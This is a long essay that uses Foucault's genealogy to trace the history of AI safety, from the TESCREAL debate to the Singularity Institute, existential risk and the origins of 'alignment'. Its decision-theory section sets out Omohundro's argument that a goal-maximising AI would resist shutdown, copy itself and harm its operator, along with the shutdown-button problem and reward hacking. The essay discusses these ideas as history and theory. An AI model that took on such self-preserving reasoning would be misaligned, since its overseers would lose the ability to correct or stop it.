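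The seven ideologies in the acronym overlap a good deal. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Extropians were the first organised transhumanists and leaned libertarian. Singularitarians expect a self-improving AI to transform history. Cosmists hope our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which holds that what we do now matters mostly for its effects on the far future. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that they invented the acronym to save space, because so many people in their draft belonged to several of these groups that listing the memberships each time had become unmanageable.

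In the same conversation, Torres divides eugenics into two waves according to method. First-wave eugenicists tried to change populations over many generations by influencing who had children. In the United States, state authorities sterilised more than 60,000 people for this purpose. The second wave began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering, and later the prospect of other technologies, made it possible to imagine changing individuals directly. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle, so the origin story depends mostly on the link between transhumanism and the first wave.

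That link runs mainly through the biologist Julian Huxley. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and Dürr, in *Transhumanism*, reports that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and kept supporting eugenics after the war. Globaia, an organisation that has published a digest of the article, says he developed transhumanism while he was president, but the dates do not quite fit. Correcting the date does not weaken the link much, because Huxley had been an officer of the society in the 1930s. He clearly saw transcending humanity and improving its stock as parts of one project.

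It is harder to show that modern transhumanists took the project from Huxley. The philosopher Max More and a colleague founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, some thirty years after Huxley's essay. Bostrom credits Huxley with the word "transhumanism" in his 2005 history of transhumanist thought, but movements often adopt ancestors after the fact, and similar ideas can arise separately. Krementsov (2018), in *Science of the Future*, compares Francis Galton, the English founder of eugenics, with the Russian doctor Vasilii Florinskii. Both worked on improving humankind in the nineteenth century without knowing of the other's efforts.

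From the 1990s onwards, there is much better evidence that the groups had people in common. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky founded both the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Nobody seriously disputes these facts, and they are enough to show that the later groups had ties to each other.

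However, a shared member is not enough to show that an idea passed from one group to another. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society. Some early conservationists were eugenicists, and historians have good reason to write about that. But few people would conclude that eugenics is the basis of wildlife conservation, and anyone who did would have to show how eugenic ideas shaped conservation work.

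Gebru and Torres also point to shared claims. The clearest case is in an influential 2002 paper, where Bostrom listed existential risks such as nuclear war and a hostile superintelligence. He included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and the species will decline. He raised little alarm about this, since he observed that IQ scores had been rising. Even so, the idea comes from first-wave eugenics, and finding it in one of the founding documents of the study of existential risk is very useful to a genealogist.

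Gebru and Torres also stress that people across the bundle prize intelligence and want to maximise some quantity of value. These links are much looser, since chess clubs also prize intelligence and economists also maximise quantities. For singularitarianism, the evidence points to Good rather than Huxley, because Vinge got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. Both origin stories therefore rely on the same paragraph by Good, but one treats him as a respectable ancestor and the other as the source of a suspect ideology.

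The evidence about present attitudes is the ugliest. In 1996 members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote to such a list that Black people were more stupid than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He apologised in January 2023, when the email became public, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) called his words reprehensible and racist in its *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*. Torres says several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. According to the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, CEA had tested a scheme for scoring people that deducted points for an ordinary IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. The scoring scheme is stronger evidence than the emails because an organisation tested it and somebody must have approved it.

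### The replies

In a reply titled *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label captures assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, but both believe that human minds are not unique and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose quarrels would strike a medieval peasant as minor next to their shared belief in elections. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. For example, an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist.

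Effective altruism has a separate source in the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief. Someone who came to AI through Singer and a machine learning course did not get there by way of Huxley. Torres does connect Singer to the bundle, through a 1980s book that defends infanticide for some disabled newborns. Many disabled people find that book abhorrent. But Singer and his co-author, Helga Kuhse, were arguing about what makes killing wrong and what parents may decide, not about improving a population.

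*Against TESCREALISM* objects more crudely that anybody can discredit anything by grouping it with bad things, as people do when they attack moderate Muslims by way of extremists. The objection is not decisive, because the overlapping memberships of the 1990s and 2000s show that Gebru and Torres did not pick the seven ideologies at random. It applies better to the edges of the set, where, say, a donor to malaria charities may be connected to members of the Extropian mailing list only through a shared acquaintance at Oxford.

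James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, accuse the critics of conspiracy thinking and say that the acronym excuses lazy scholarship. They discuss their own left-wing futurism in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes has a stake in the dispute because he ran the World Transhumanist Association and founded his present institute with Bostrom. Still, socialist transhumanists exist, which makes it hard to describe the bundle as a single politics. The charge of conspiracy is less fair, since Gebru and Torres do not claim that anyone planned all this. According to Globaia's digest, many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

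Much of the dispute is about what "eugenics" means. Torres says that transhumanism is uncontroversially a version of it, since some defenders of human enhancement call their view "liberal eugenics" to distinguish it from state coercion. In his 2023 apology, Bostrom said that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, and pointed out that bioethicists sometimes use it broadly enough to cover genetic screening during IVF. Gebru and Torres need no history to show that transhumanists are eugenicists in this broad sense, because that is true by definition. To tie transhumanism to eugenics in the narrow sense, which covers forced sterilisation and the ranking of races, they need a history showing that something of the old practice survived.

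Two studies of transhumanism suggest that moving eugenic choices from the state to the family preserves more of the old practice than defenders of the change admit. Lakshmanan (2018), in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, examines how thinkers such as Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu disown the old eugenics on the ground that individuals, not governments, should make these decisions. *Creating a Higher Breed* finds that defence untenable. Savulescu has argued that parents have a moral obligation to choose the child who can expect the best life, which goes well beyond leaving them free to choose. This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing carried over from eugenics into transhumanism, but it has little bearing on AI safety researchers who have no view on embryo selection.

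### Both stories by Foucault's standard

Gebru and Torres do not claim to follow Foucault. Comparing their article with his essay shows what kind of history they wrote, but it cannot show that the history is wrong. Historians of many schools look for continuities and often find them.

Foucault would have approved of part of Gebru and Torres's work. He thought that learning about the lowly beginnings of an idea could end people's infatuation with it, and the 1996 emails are worth reading for anyone who believes that the study of existential risk came from disinterested concern for humanity. Gebru and Torres searched mailing lists and forgotten manifestos, which is the kind of patient work he asked for. They also refuse to accept claims about benefiting humanity at face value.

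Tracing descent, for Foucault, breaks one thing up into many, whereas Gebru and Torres argue that seven things that look separate are one. Foucault also wrote that the genealogist does not have to show that the past "continues secretly to animate the present" in a form fixed at the beginning. Gebru and Torres's idea of a eugenic framework that shapes the work of people who have never heard of Huxley comes very close to this kind of secret influence. Foucault did allow that old mistakes can mark later generations, even in their bodies, so he would not have ruled out a lasting prejudice, but he would have wanted to know how each generation acquired it.

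Torres's later *TESCREAL* gives the movement a second root in nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, which did not begin in Anglo-American eugenics. With two roots, the story looks a little more like descent in Foucault's sense, though Torres still describes the result as one movement.

The founders' story offers weak evidence of connections. Its three men had different aims, and only one has a well-documented influence on the people who later worried about AI, so the story is best read as a list of early statements. The TESCREAL story has many good connections from about 1990 onwards and weaker ones before that. It is convincing as an account of one source of the AGI movement and of part of AI safety, but it goes well beyond the evidence as an account of what either essentially is.

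### What would show continuity

Gebru and Torres hold that discriminatory attitudes persist in the AGI movement "as a result" of its eugenic ancestry, and this causal claim is the one in the article that most needs support. To support it, they would first need to show that the attitudes are more common there than elsewhere. Torres describes their own first article in the series as a catalogue of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". The catalogue proves that the attitudes exist, but it can't show how common they are, because Torres chose the items for being shocking. A survey would help if it put the same questions to AI researchers and to people of similar age and background in, for instance, finance or academic philosophy. If the answers were much the same, the simplest explanation would be that both groups picked up the prejudices of the society around them.

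A difference between the groups would not show where it came from. If it came through transhumanism, it should be larger among people who entered the field by that route than among those who came from global health or computer science. Records of the early mailing lists may also show whether members learned their views on race and IQ there or already held them when they joined. For example, views that someone had taken from *The Bell Curve* before joining in 1995 did not come from Huxley.

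Eugenics is also linked to AI in other ways. Galton devised the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and his followers Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, both committed eugenicists, built much of modern statistics. Nearly everyone in machine learning uses these tools, including people who have spent their careers opposing racism. IQ research is a more direct link. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, quoted a definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. This is a documented case of an idea passing from IQ research into the study of AGI without the Extropians' involvement. It supports the suspicion that the word "intelligence" brought some unwelcome history with it, but it also makes transhumanism look less central to the link between eugenics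 and AI.

Finally, a historian who claims continuity should also say what did not continue. First-wave eugenicists wanted immigration quotas and sterilisation laws, and they worried about the birth rate of the poor. If the movement to build AGI has dropped most of this but kept the ranking of minds, the historian can ask who kept the ranking and what they used it for. The thesis that the ranking survived would be narrower than the claim that seven ideologies share a single ancestry, and the archives of the 1990s would be enough to test much of it.

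## Tracing descent

The founders' story and the eugenics thesis both give AI safety a line of ancestors. In section 3 of his essay, Foucault describes the analysis of *Herkunft*, or descent, a way of studying ancestry that does not produce such a line.

### Many beginnings

In ordinary German, *Herkunft* means the stock a person comes from, such as a family, a tradition or a social class. Foucault's French word for it is *provenance*. Clare O'Farrell, commenting on the essay on the website Foucault News in 2003, found the usual English translation, "descent", unhelpful and posted an alternative that uses "where things come from".

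People often ask where someone comes from to say what that person is, Greek or English for instance. Foucault looks instead for marks too small to characterise a whole person or idea, which cross in a network that is hard to untangle. He repeats Nietzsche's joke about the Germans, who tried to explain their contradictions by saying that they had two souls. For Foucault, two souls is as misleading as one, because the mixture had many more parts. A historian makes the same mistake by splitting AI safety into people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction, then writing one story for each.

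Foucault says that countless events lie behind any single trait or concept, events "thanks to which, against which" it formed. The "against" is easy to neglect. Decimal arithmetic and the French Revolution helped produce the metric system, but so did the hundreds of local weights and measures it replaced, which people had complained about for generations. A history that listed only the helpful influences would leave out why anyone wanted a new system.

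Foucault also asks for a record of the accidents, reversals and "faulty calculations" behind things that people still value. The genealogist should leave these events scattered, as they were, and not join them into a continuous development. He compares an inheritance to an unstable pile of cracked, mismatched layers that can endanger the person who inherits it, rather than to a possession that grows safely over time. For example, someone who takes over a theory drawn from three sources may find out much later that the sources disagree.

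### Whether descent marks the body

Foucault means literally that descent marks the body. If fathers mistake effects for causes or believe in an afterlife, he writes, their children's bodies will suffer. His main support is a passage from *The Dawn*, where Nietzsche speculates about why people came to admire the contemplative life. In barbarous ages, a man who was tired or ill was less dangerous to others, and so seemed better. His gloomy thoughts then made him a thinker or a prophet.

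This does not show that a father's bad metaphysics directly affects his child's digestion. Beliefs affect bodies by changing how people eat, work and treat one another, and a historian can look for evidence of each of these changes.

The example of the scholar is more useful. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche suggests that a clerk's son who becomes a scholar will think he has solved a problem once he has sorted it under headings, and that a lawyer's son will want above all to win his case. Foucault takes his examples of the scribe and the lawyer from this passage. Neither example depends on heredity, since an apprentice could pick up the same habits from a master.

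What Foucault says about working habits applies to AI safety, though most of what he says about the body does not, because a field of ideas has no body. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself to program, released his early essays much as programmers release software, with version numbers and notices marking old parts as obsolete. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes similar habits at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom sorted vague ideas into categories. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, put numbers on things, while the engineer Eric Drexler started with a blueprint.

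A historian can check habits of this kind by looking at how the same people write about other subjects. The habits are still fairly weak evidence, because Nietzsche's description of lawyers' sons is a caricature and most programmers have never put a version number on an essay.

### Tracing a field in practice

Foucault's remarks about descent can be turned into a procedure with three parts.

1. Split the name into traits. Each trait should be specific enough that somebody could hold it and reject the others. The split is a choice, and another historian could reasonably make a different one, so it helps to look for real people who held one trait alone.
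2. For each trait, find the texts and events thanks to which and against which it formed. Ask what the writer had read, what the occasion was and whom the writer wanted to refute. A writer's own acknowledgement is better evidence than membership of the same mailing list, and both are better than a likeness between two texts.
3. Record what people abandoned. Discarded plans and arguments show which parts of the result were optional, and they are usually the first things that a movement's own histories leave out.

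Five traits describe much of AI safety up to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): the concept of existential risk, the argument that most goals give an agent reasons to resist shutdown, friendly AI, decision theory, and expected-value reasoning about future people. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Several of the people involved, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Drexler, knew one another from the Extropian mailing list of the 1990s. In February 2000 another list, SL4, opened for discussion of superintelligent AI and related subjects. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rate how startling ideas about the future were.

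### The Singularity Institute's reversal

On 1 January 2000, when he was twenty, Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) to the Extropian list and two others. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and AI was the best way to get ahead of it, so he set a target date of 2010 and said 2005 would be better.

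Yudkowsky's plan was for open-source volunteers to write the core of the system and for an industry selling AI tools to programmers to develop it further. If new laws got in the way, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. In the plan's aims, he treated AI as protection against extinction, not as a possible cause of it.

He had a philosophical reason as well. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a blog post he wrote in 2008, reconstructs his argument from 1997. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility makes no difference to any expected-utility calculation and people should act as if life has a meaning. Since humans have failed to discover what it is, they should build a superintelligence that can. Anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody was, by this argument, either claiming that killing everybody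 would be right or denying that anything was right, and in the second case had no grounds for objecting.

Yudkowsky now thinks the argument has many flaws. The most important is its assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be bound by what humans mean by "right". A machine could understand what people think is right but have no reason to do it.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to a later strategy update by MIRI, the institute's name since 2013, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. A mistake about AI, of the kind Foucault calls a faulty calculation, thus led to the founding of the organisation that did perhaps the most to spread early worry about AI.

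The founders soon revised the plan, at first for reasons unrelated to danger. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked large parts of it obsolete because he now thought a small private team might do the whole job with fewer resources.

Next, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to explain how to design a benevolent AI. Burden and colleagues summarise the design as an AI whose main goal would be to become friendlier, and which would refine its idea of friendliness from experience. Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous, was among those who praised the book, although Yudkowsky had originally planned to develop AI before nanotechnology arrived.

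Yet Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about speed. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another post on Read the Sequences, he says that friendliness began as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless, and that he still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* traces the real break to a science fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. In the story, a physical effect forced a particular outcome without any mind behind it. He already had two examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and this third one led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, which steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He saw that such a process could steer towards anything, depending on what its designers had put in. He concluded that his 1997 design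 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

The date of this change is uncertain. Yudkowsky says he no longer remembers the year or the order of events, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the post first appeared, thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier. The history on MIRI's website dates it between 2000 and 2003.

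Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology, makes the reversal look messier than any of these accounts. The institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, which fits awkwardly with the story that it began by pursuing speed alone. But charities normally file each year's form during the next year, so the forms may not go back to the founding, and by 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about friendliness. The institute was also still paying for AI development in 2008, five years after it had supposedly turned to safety. That year it made a grant to help found OpenCog, a project to build general AI led by Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research until 2010.

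Some of the abandoned plans influenced later work. In 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language to help build the AI, but cancelled it in 2003. That spring Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. He wrote it, in effect, as a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006. Those posts became the starting material for LessWrong in 2009. LessWrong's interest in human reasoning therefore comes partly from an effort to recruit programmers for an AI that was never built.

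### Existential risk and future people

The concept of existential risk came out of the same circles by another route. In May, Bostrom (2001) told the Extropian list in *Existential Risks* that he had a presentable version of a paper from a recent gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He would give it again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. In the Foresight Institute's notice *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote of "what I call" existential risks and wondered whether the paper might become a Foresight white paper.

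The abstract that Bostrom sent to the list mentions nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The version he published in a journal in 2002 adds a clause about "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust". The earlier abstract suggests that the concept came from conversations among people who expected nanotechnology, whereas someone who read only the published one might trace it to Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons. The evidence is slight, since the full draft may well have discussed nuclear war, but Foucault tells genealogists to look for small differences of this kind.

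Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, argued against ordinary risk management, in which people learn from their mistakes, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. The word "potential" in his definition of existential risk comes from transhumanism. He classified the risks by how they would affect humanity's chances of becoming posthuman, so a future in which people survived indefinitely but never developed further could also count as a disaster. Many people who now use the term "existential risk" have no view about becoming posthuman, but they still speak of humanity's potential.

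The 2002 paper also ranks the ways humanity might suddenly die out, though later writers in the field mostly dropped the ranking. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down.

Bostrom made the argument about future people in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity could settle the nearby galaxies, then on a fairly cautious estimate each second of delay loses about a hundred trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and over a billion years, a one per cent better chance of having any future at all is worth as much as ten million years of that future. A utilitarian should therefore accept a very long delay in return for a small reduction in existential risk. In *The concept of existential risk* (2011),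 he claimed that many theories of value besides utilitarianism support a similar conclusion.

One possible source of this argument is the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of people, because of all the future lives that would never happen. Bostrom lived in Parfit's house at Oxford, as Ough recounts, but he came to Oxford after he had written the paper on existential risk, so the concept can't have come from living there. He could have read Parfit's book long before, and a historian would need to go through his footnotes and early letters to find out.

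Effective altruism brought expected-value reasoning into AI safety from work on global poverty. Ord had read Peter Singer's argument about the duty to help distant strangers, looked for the most cost-effective charities and found that they treated neglected diseases in poor countries. In 2009 he met a graduate student, Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill), in a graveyard. They talked about giving for five hours and went on to found Giving What We Can. By then Ord was also working for Bostrom.

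Some effective altruists moved from comparing treatments for disease to making similar calculations about future people. The calculations look alike on paper, but researchers can count the patients who recover and cannot count people who may never exist. Other effective altruists were slower to make the move. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute.

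### Decision theory and the off switch

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. It came to AI safety from economics and mainstream AI research, with little influence from transhumanism. As Burden and colleagues note, researchers across AI were already modelling their systems as agents that maximise expected value.

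The traits in this history had different uses at different times, and decision theory is the clearest case. In 1997 Yudkowsky used it to argue that people should build a superintelligence. After he changed his mind, he used it to describe what a machine would do, and concluded that the machine could be fatal. On LessWrong, he and others also argued against causal decision theory, the version most philosophers favoured, and looked for better theories, partly because an AI that could rewrite itself might replace a theory it found inadequate.

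The shutdown argument came from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist trained in physics. At a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, he spoke after Ron Arkin, who had given a talk on the ethics of military robots and joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm, according to the version on his website (Self-Aware Systems, *The Basic AI Drives*, 2009). In the conference paper, Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions such a robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

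In Omohundro's argument, the robot ranks possible futures by how much good chess it gets to play. If someone unplugs it, it plays no chess, so that future ranks very low, and the robot has a reason to prevent it even without fear or a will to live. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

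Omohundro was arguing against roboticists who tell nervous visitors that they can always unplug the machine. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that his argument made people at his lectures stand up, red in the face and screaming, though his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic. In the 2008 paper he thanked Yudkowsky, Drexler and Goertzel, among others, for their comments, which is good evidence that he was connected with the people already discussed. This does not show that he got the argument from them. But *Creating Friendly AI* had already described an AI that turns the solar system into computers to solve a problem in mathematics, so part of the idea was circulating among them seven years earlier.

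Bostrom later extended Omohundro's list under the name "instrumental convergence". He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis contradicts the assumption on which the Singularity Institute was founded, but Bostrom could have argued for it without the institute in mind, because philosophers since Socrates have argued that anyone who really knows what is good will want it.

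### Where the traits conflict

These traits fit together less well than their long association suggests. The first conflict was between friendliness and speed. In 2008, Yudkowsky described his change of heart in a post called *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied in the comments that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. Legg wanted the first powerful system to be as safe as possible, and if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence anyway, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added as a separate part, because it depended on how the whole AI worked.

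Expected-value reasoning can favour either side, so it did not settle the dispute. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could protect us from nanotechnology, and that total risk would be lowest if people built one, with great care, as soon as possible. In *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year, he accepted millions of years of delay in exchange for a little more safety. The two claims are compatible if speed reduces total risk, but judging whether it does requires estimates of the dangers that nobody could make with much confidence.

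Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the case for friendly AI to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs every ordinary consideration. Someone replied that the wager fails for two reasons, neither of which they thought was a problem for friendly AI. Pascal had no good ground for thinking Christianity much more likely than a religion that saves only non-Christians, and anyone who accepts such bets can be swayed by any belief that promises enormous rewards. The case for worrying also does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people. If the chance of a dangerous AI is substantial, the possible deaths of everyone now alive are reason enough to worry.

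Friendly AI is also in tension with decision theory. People want a friendly machine to let them correct it, but Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI found that this is hard to build into an agent that maximises expected utility. Burden and colleagues explain the difficulty with the example of a shutdown button. If the designers give shutdown too low a utility, the agent will resist it, and if they give it too high a utility, the agent will try to get its overseers to press the button. If they make the agent exactly indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and then force a shutdown unless the results are very good.

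Soares's result is a problem for machines that maximise expected utility. Burden and colleagues point out that people are generally intelligent without obviously doing this, and it is unclear whether advanced AI systems would have to. Someone may therefore accept that a utility maximiser would resist shutdown and still doubt that anyone will build one.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put most of these ideas into one argument, and many later readers met them there already combined. According to Ough, Bostrom had been writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book.

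### Two common errors

The first error is to mistake resemblance for descent. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed dangerous AI at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004). Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a 2013 MIRI blog post that described his analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though largely consistent with their views. Posner feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it never reconsiders its goal. Both writers conclude that a machine may turn against people, but by nearly opposite steps, so comparing the steps of two arguments is better than comparing their conclusions.

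Historians can also create a resemblance by describing an old text in newer words. The same timeline summarises *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about a program that spreads between computers, by saying that the program develops "convergent instrumental subgoals" and plans a "treacherous turn". Bostrom introduced these terms decades after the novel came out. The novel may well have influenced somebody, but the summary makes it sound as if the novel already contained Bostrom's theory.

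The second error is to treat a start date as an origin. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, but a writer who says that AI safety began then gives the founders a purpose that they took on later. It is more careful to write that three people set up a charity to build a superintelligence. It also helps to look at 1999, when Yudkowsky was planning to outrun nanotechnology with open-source software, and Bostrom, who had just helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, was writing a doctoral thesis about probability.

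## Finding the struggles from which an idea emerged

Most of the materials of AI safety existed by about 2008, but listing them does not explain why an idea took on a particular meaning at one time and later lost it. In section 4 of his essay, Foucault assigns that question to the study of *Entstehung*, or emergence.

### Emergence in the essay

Foucault asks which forces met when a thing appeared, and he takes several examples from Nietzsche. A species or a people under constant threat becomes uniform and durable because it has to hold together. Once it has won, its members compete with one another and grow more varied. A force that is losing strength may also recover by turning against itself. Nietzsche thought the Reformation began in Germany because the Church was least corrupt there and still had the strength to attack itself.

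The word "good" is Foucault's main example. He says it emerged in the gap between the nobles and the people they dominated, and he credits neither side with it. He calls this gap a "non-place" because the adversaries do not belong to a common space. Unlike two chess players, who share a board and a set of rules, Nietzsche's nobles and slaves judged each other by different standards, and no umpire could say who was right.

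It follows, Foucault says, that nobody is responsible for an emergence and nobody can glory in it. This is sensible if it means that the result of a conflict is seldom what either side wanted. In 1949 the astronomer Fred Hoyle used the phrase "big bang" on the radio for a theory he rejected, and the theory's supporters eventually took it over. The theory ended up with a name that neither Hoyle nor its supporters had set out to give it. But people are still responsible for what they do in a conflict, and a historian who forgets this will write as if the conflict were between words rather than people.

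In Foucault's view, the winners of a struggle fix their domination in procedures that impose rights and obligations, and a rival group can seize these rules. Railway workers do something like this when they "work to rule", following every instruction in the company's manual until the trains run hours late. Foucault calls any such takeover, by force or by stealth, an interpretation, and he describes the development of humanity as a series of interpretations.

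Foucault overstates his case when he says that people can bend rules to any purpose. Officials in the American South could use literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting because they chose the questions and marked the answers. A law that gave every adult a vote would have left them much less room to do so. Foucault also says that law exists to satisfy violence and not to temper it. Nietzsche was less gloomy in the treatise from which Foucault takes much of this. He says that penal law becomes milder as a community grows stronger, and that the strong make laws partly to stop weaker groups from taking endless revenge.

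### What punishment has been for

In section 12 of the second treatise (the *Second Essay* in many English translations), Nietzsche says that a thing's present use does not reveal why it began. He compares historians who assume otherwise to people who think the hand was made for grasping. He adds that a new use can hide the old one completely.

In section 13 he separates the procedure of punishment, which is fairly stable, from its meaning, which keeps changing. He thinks the procedure is older than its use as punishment. Section 9 suggests where it came from: a community treated an offender as it already treated a hated and defeated enemy, so the forms of punishment came from war. Nietzsche then lists purposes that the same procedure has served:

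- making the offender harmless;
- compensating the victim, if only by satisfying the victim's feelings;
- isolating a disturbance before it spreads;
- making people afraid of those who judge and punish;
- recovering the advantages the offender has enjoyed, for instance through slave labour in the mines;
- removing a degenerate element, sometimes a whole branch of a family;
- celebrating over a beaten enemy;
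- making the offender, or the people watching, remember;
- charging the offender a fee for protection from revenge;
- compromising with revenge, where powerful clans still claimed it as a privilege;
- making war on an enemy of peace and law.

Nietzsche says the list is incomplete. In section 14 he rejects the purpose his contemporaries thought essential, which was to make offenders feel guilty, arguing that remorse is very rare among prisoners.

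Nietzsche admits that he based his list of the purposes punishment has served on a small and accidental collection of material, and he gives almost no dates. This hardly matters for his negative point, because a few clear changes of purpose are enough to show that nobody can safely infer a thing's beginning from its present use. But his positive claim, that every new purpose is the victory of a stronger force over a weaker one, needs far more evidence than he offers. Aspirin, for example, gained a new purpose without any such victory, when doctors who had prescribed it for pain and fever found that it also helps to prevent heart attacks.

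### When a struggle explains something

Almost every change of meaning annoys somebody, so a historian who goes looking for a struggle will almost always find one. One check is to ask whether the word would have changed without any opponents. If it would have, because the new use was convenient or the facts had changed, calling the change a struggle only redescribes it. A struggle explains the change if one side acted because of what the other had done or might do, and the result would otherwise have been different. Evidence for this can come from letters, drafts, speeches and the dates on which people switched words. It also helps to ask what the parties could do to each other, since two scholars may disagree about a definition for twenty years without either being able to make the other stop using it.

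### "Safety" and "alignment"

People worried about extinction took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher in that community, describes this in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that included harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Engineers with no interest in extinction could work on these problems, while readers of Bostrom could see early forms of his scenarios in them.

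The other party here was the rest of machine learning, where many researchers doubted that the problem was real. The newcomers chose a broad word because a narrow one would have put those researchers off, so the conflict does explain the choice. But as the word caught on, its meaning became diluted. When Krueger joined the British government's AI institute as a research director, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger says people had popularised the longer phrase to resist this dilution.

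"Alignment" has a calmer history. A LessWrong comment, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, traces it to "the value alignment problem" in an essay that Stuart Russell published in November 2014. Yudkowsky had adopted the word by 2015, and in 2018 it appeared in the names of a newsletter and an online forum. According to another recollection, *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, Russell suggested the word to MIRI in 2014, and MIRI dropped "value" so that people would not think the whole problem was teaching a machine human values. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025) points out that sociologists already used the word in a similar sense, and that Yudkowsky cited no source for it in a 2016 talk. The game Dungeons & Dragons also uses "alignment" to describe whether a character is good or evil.

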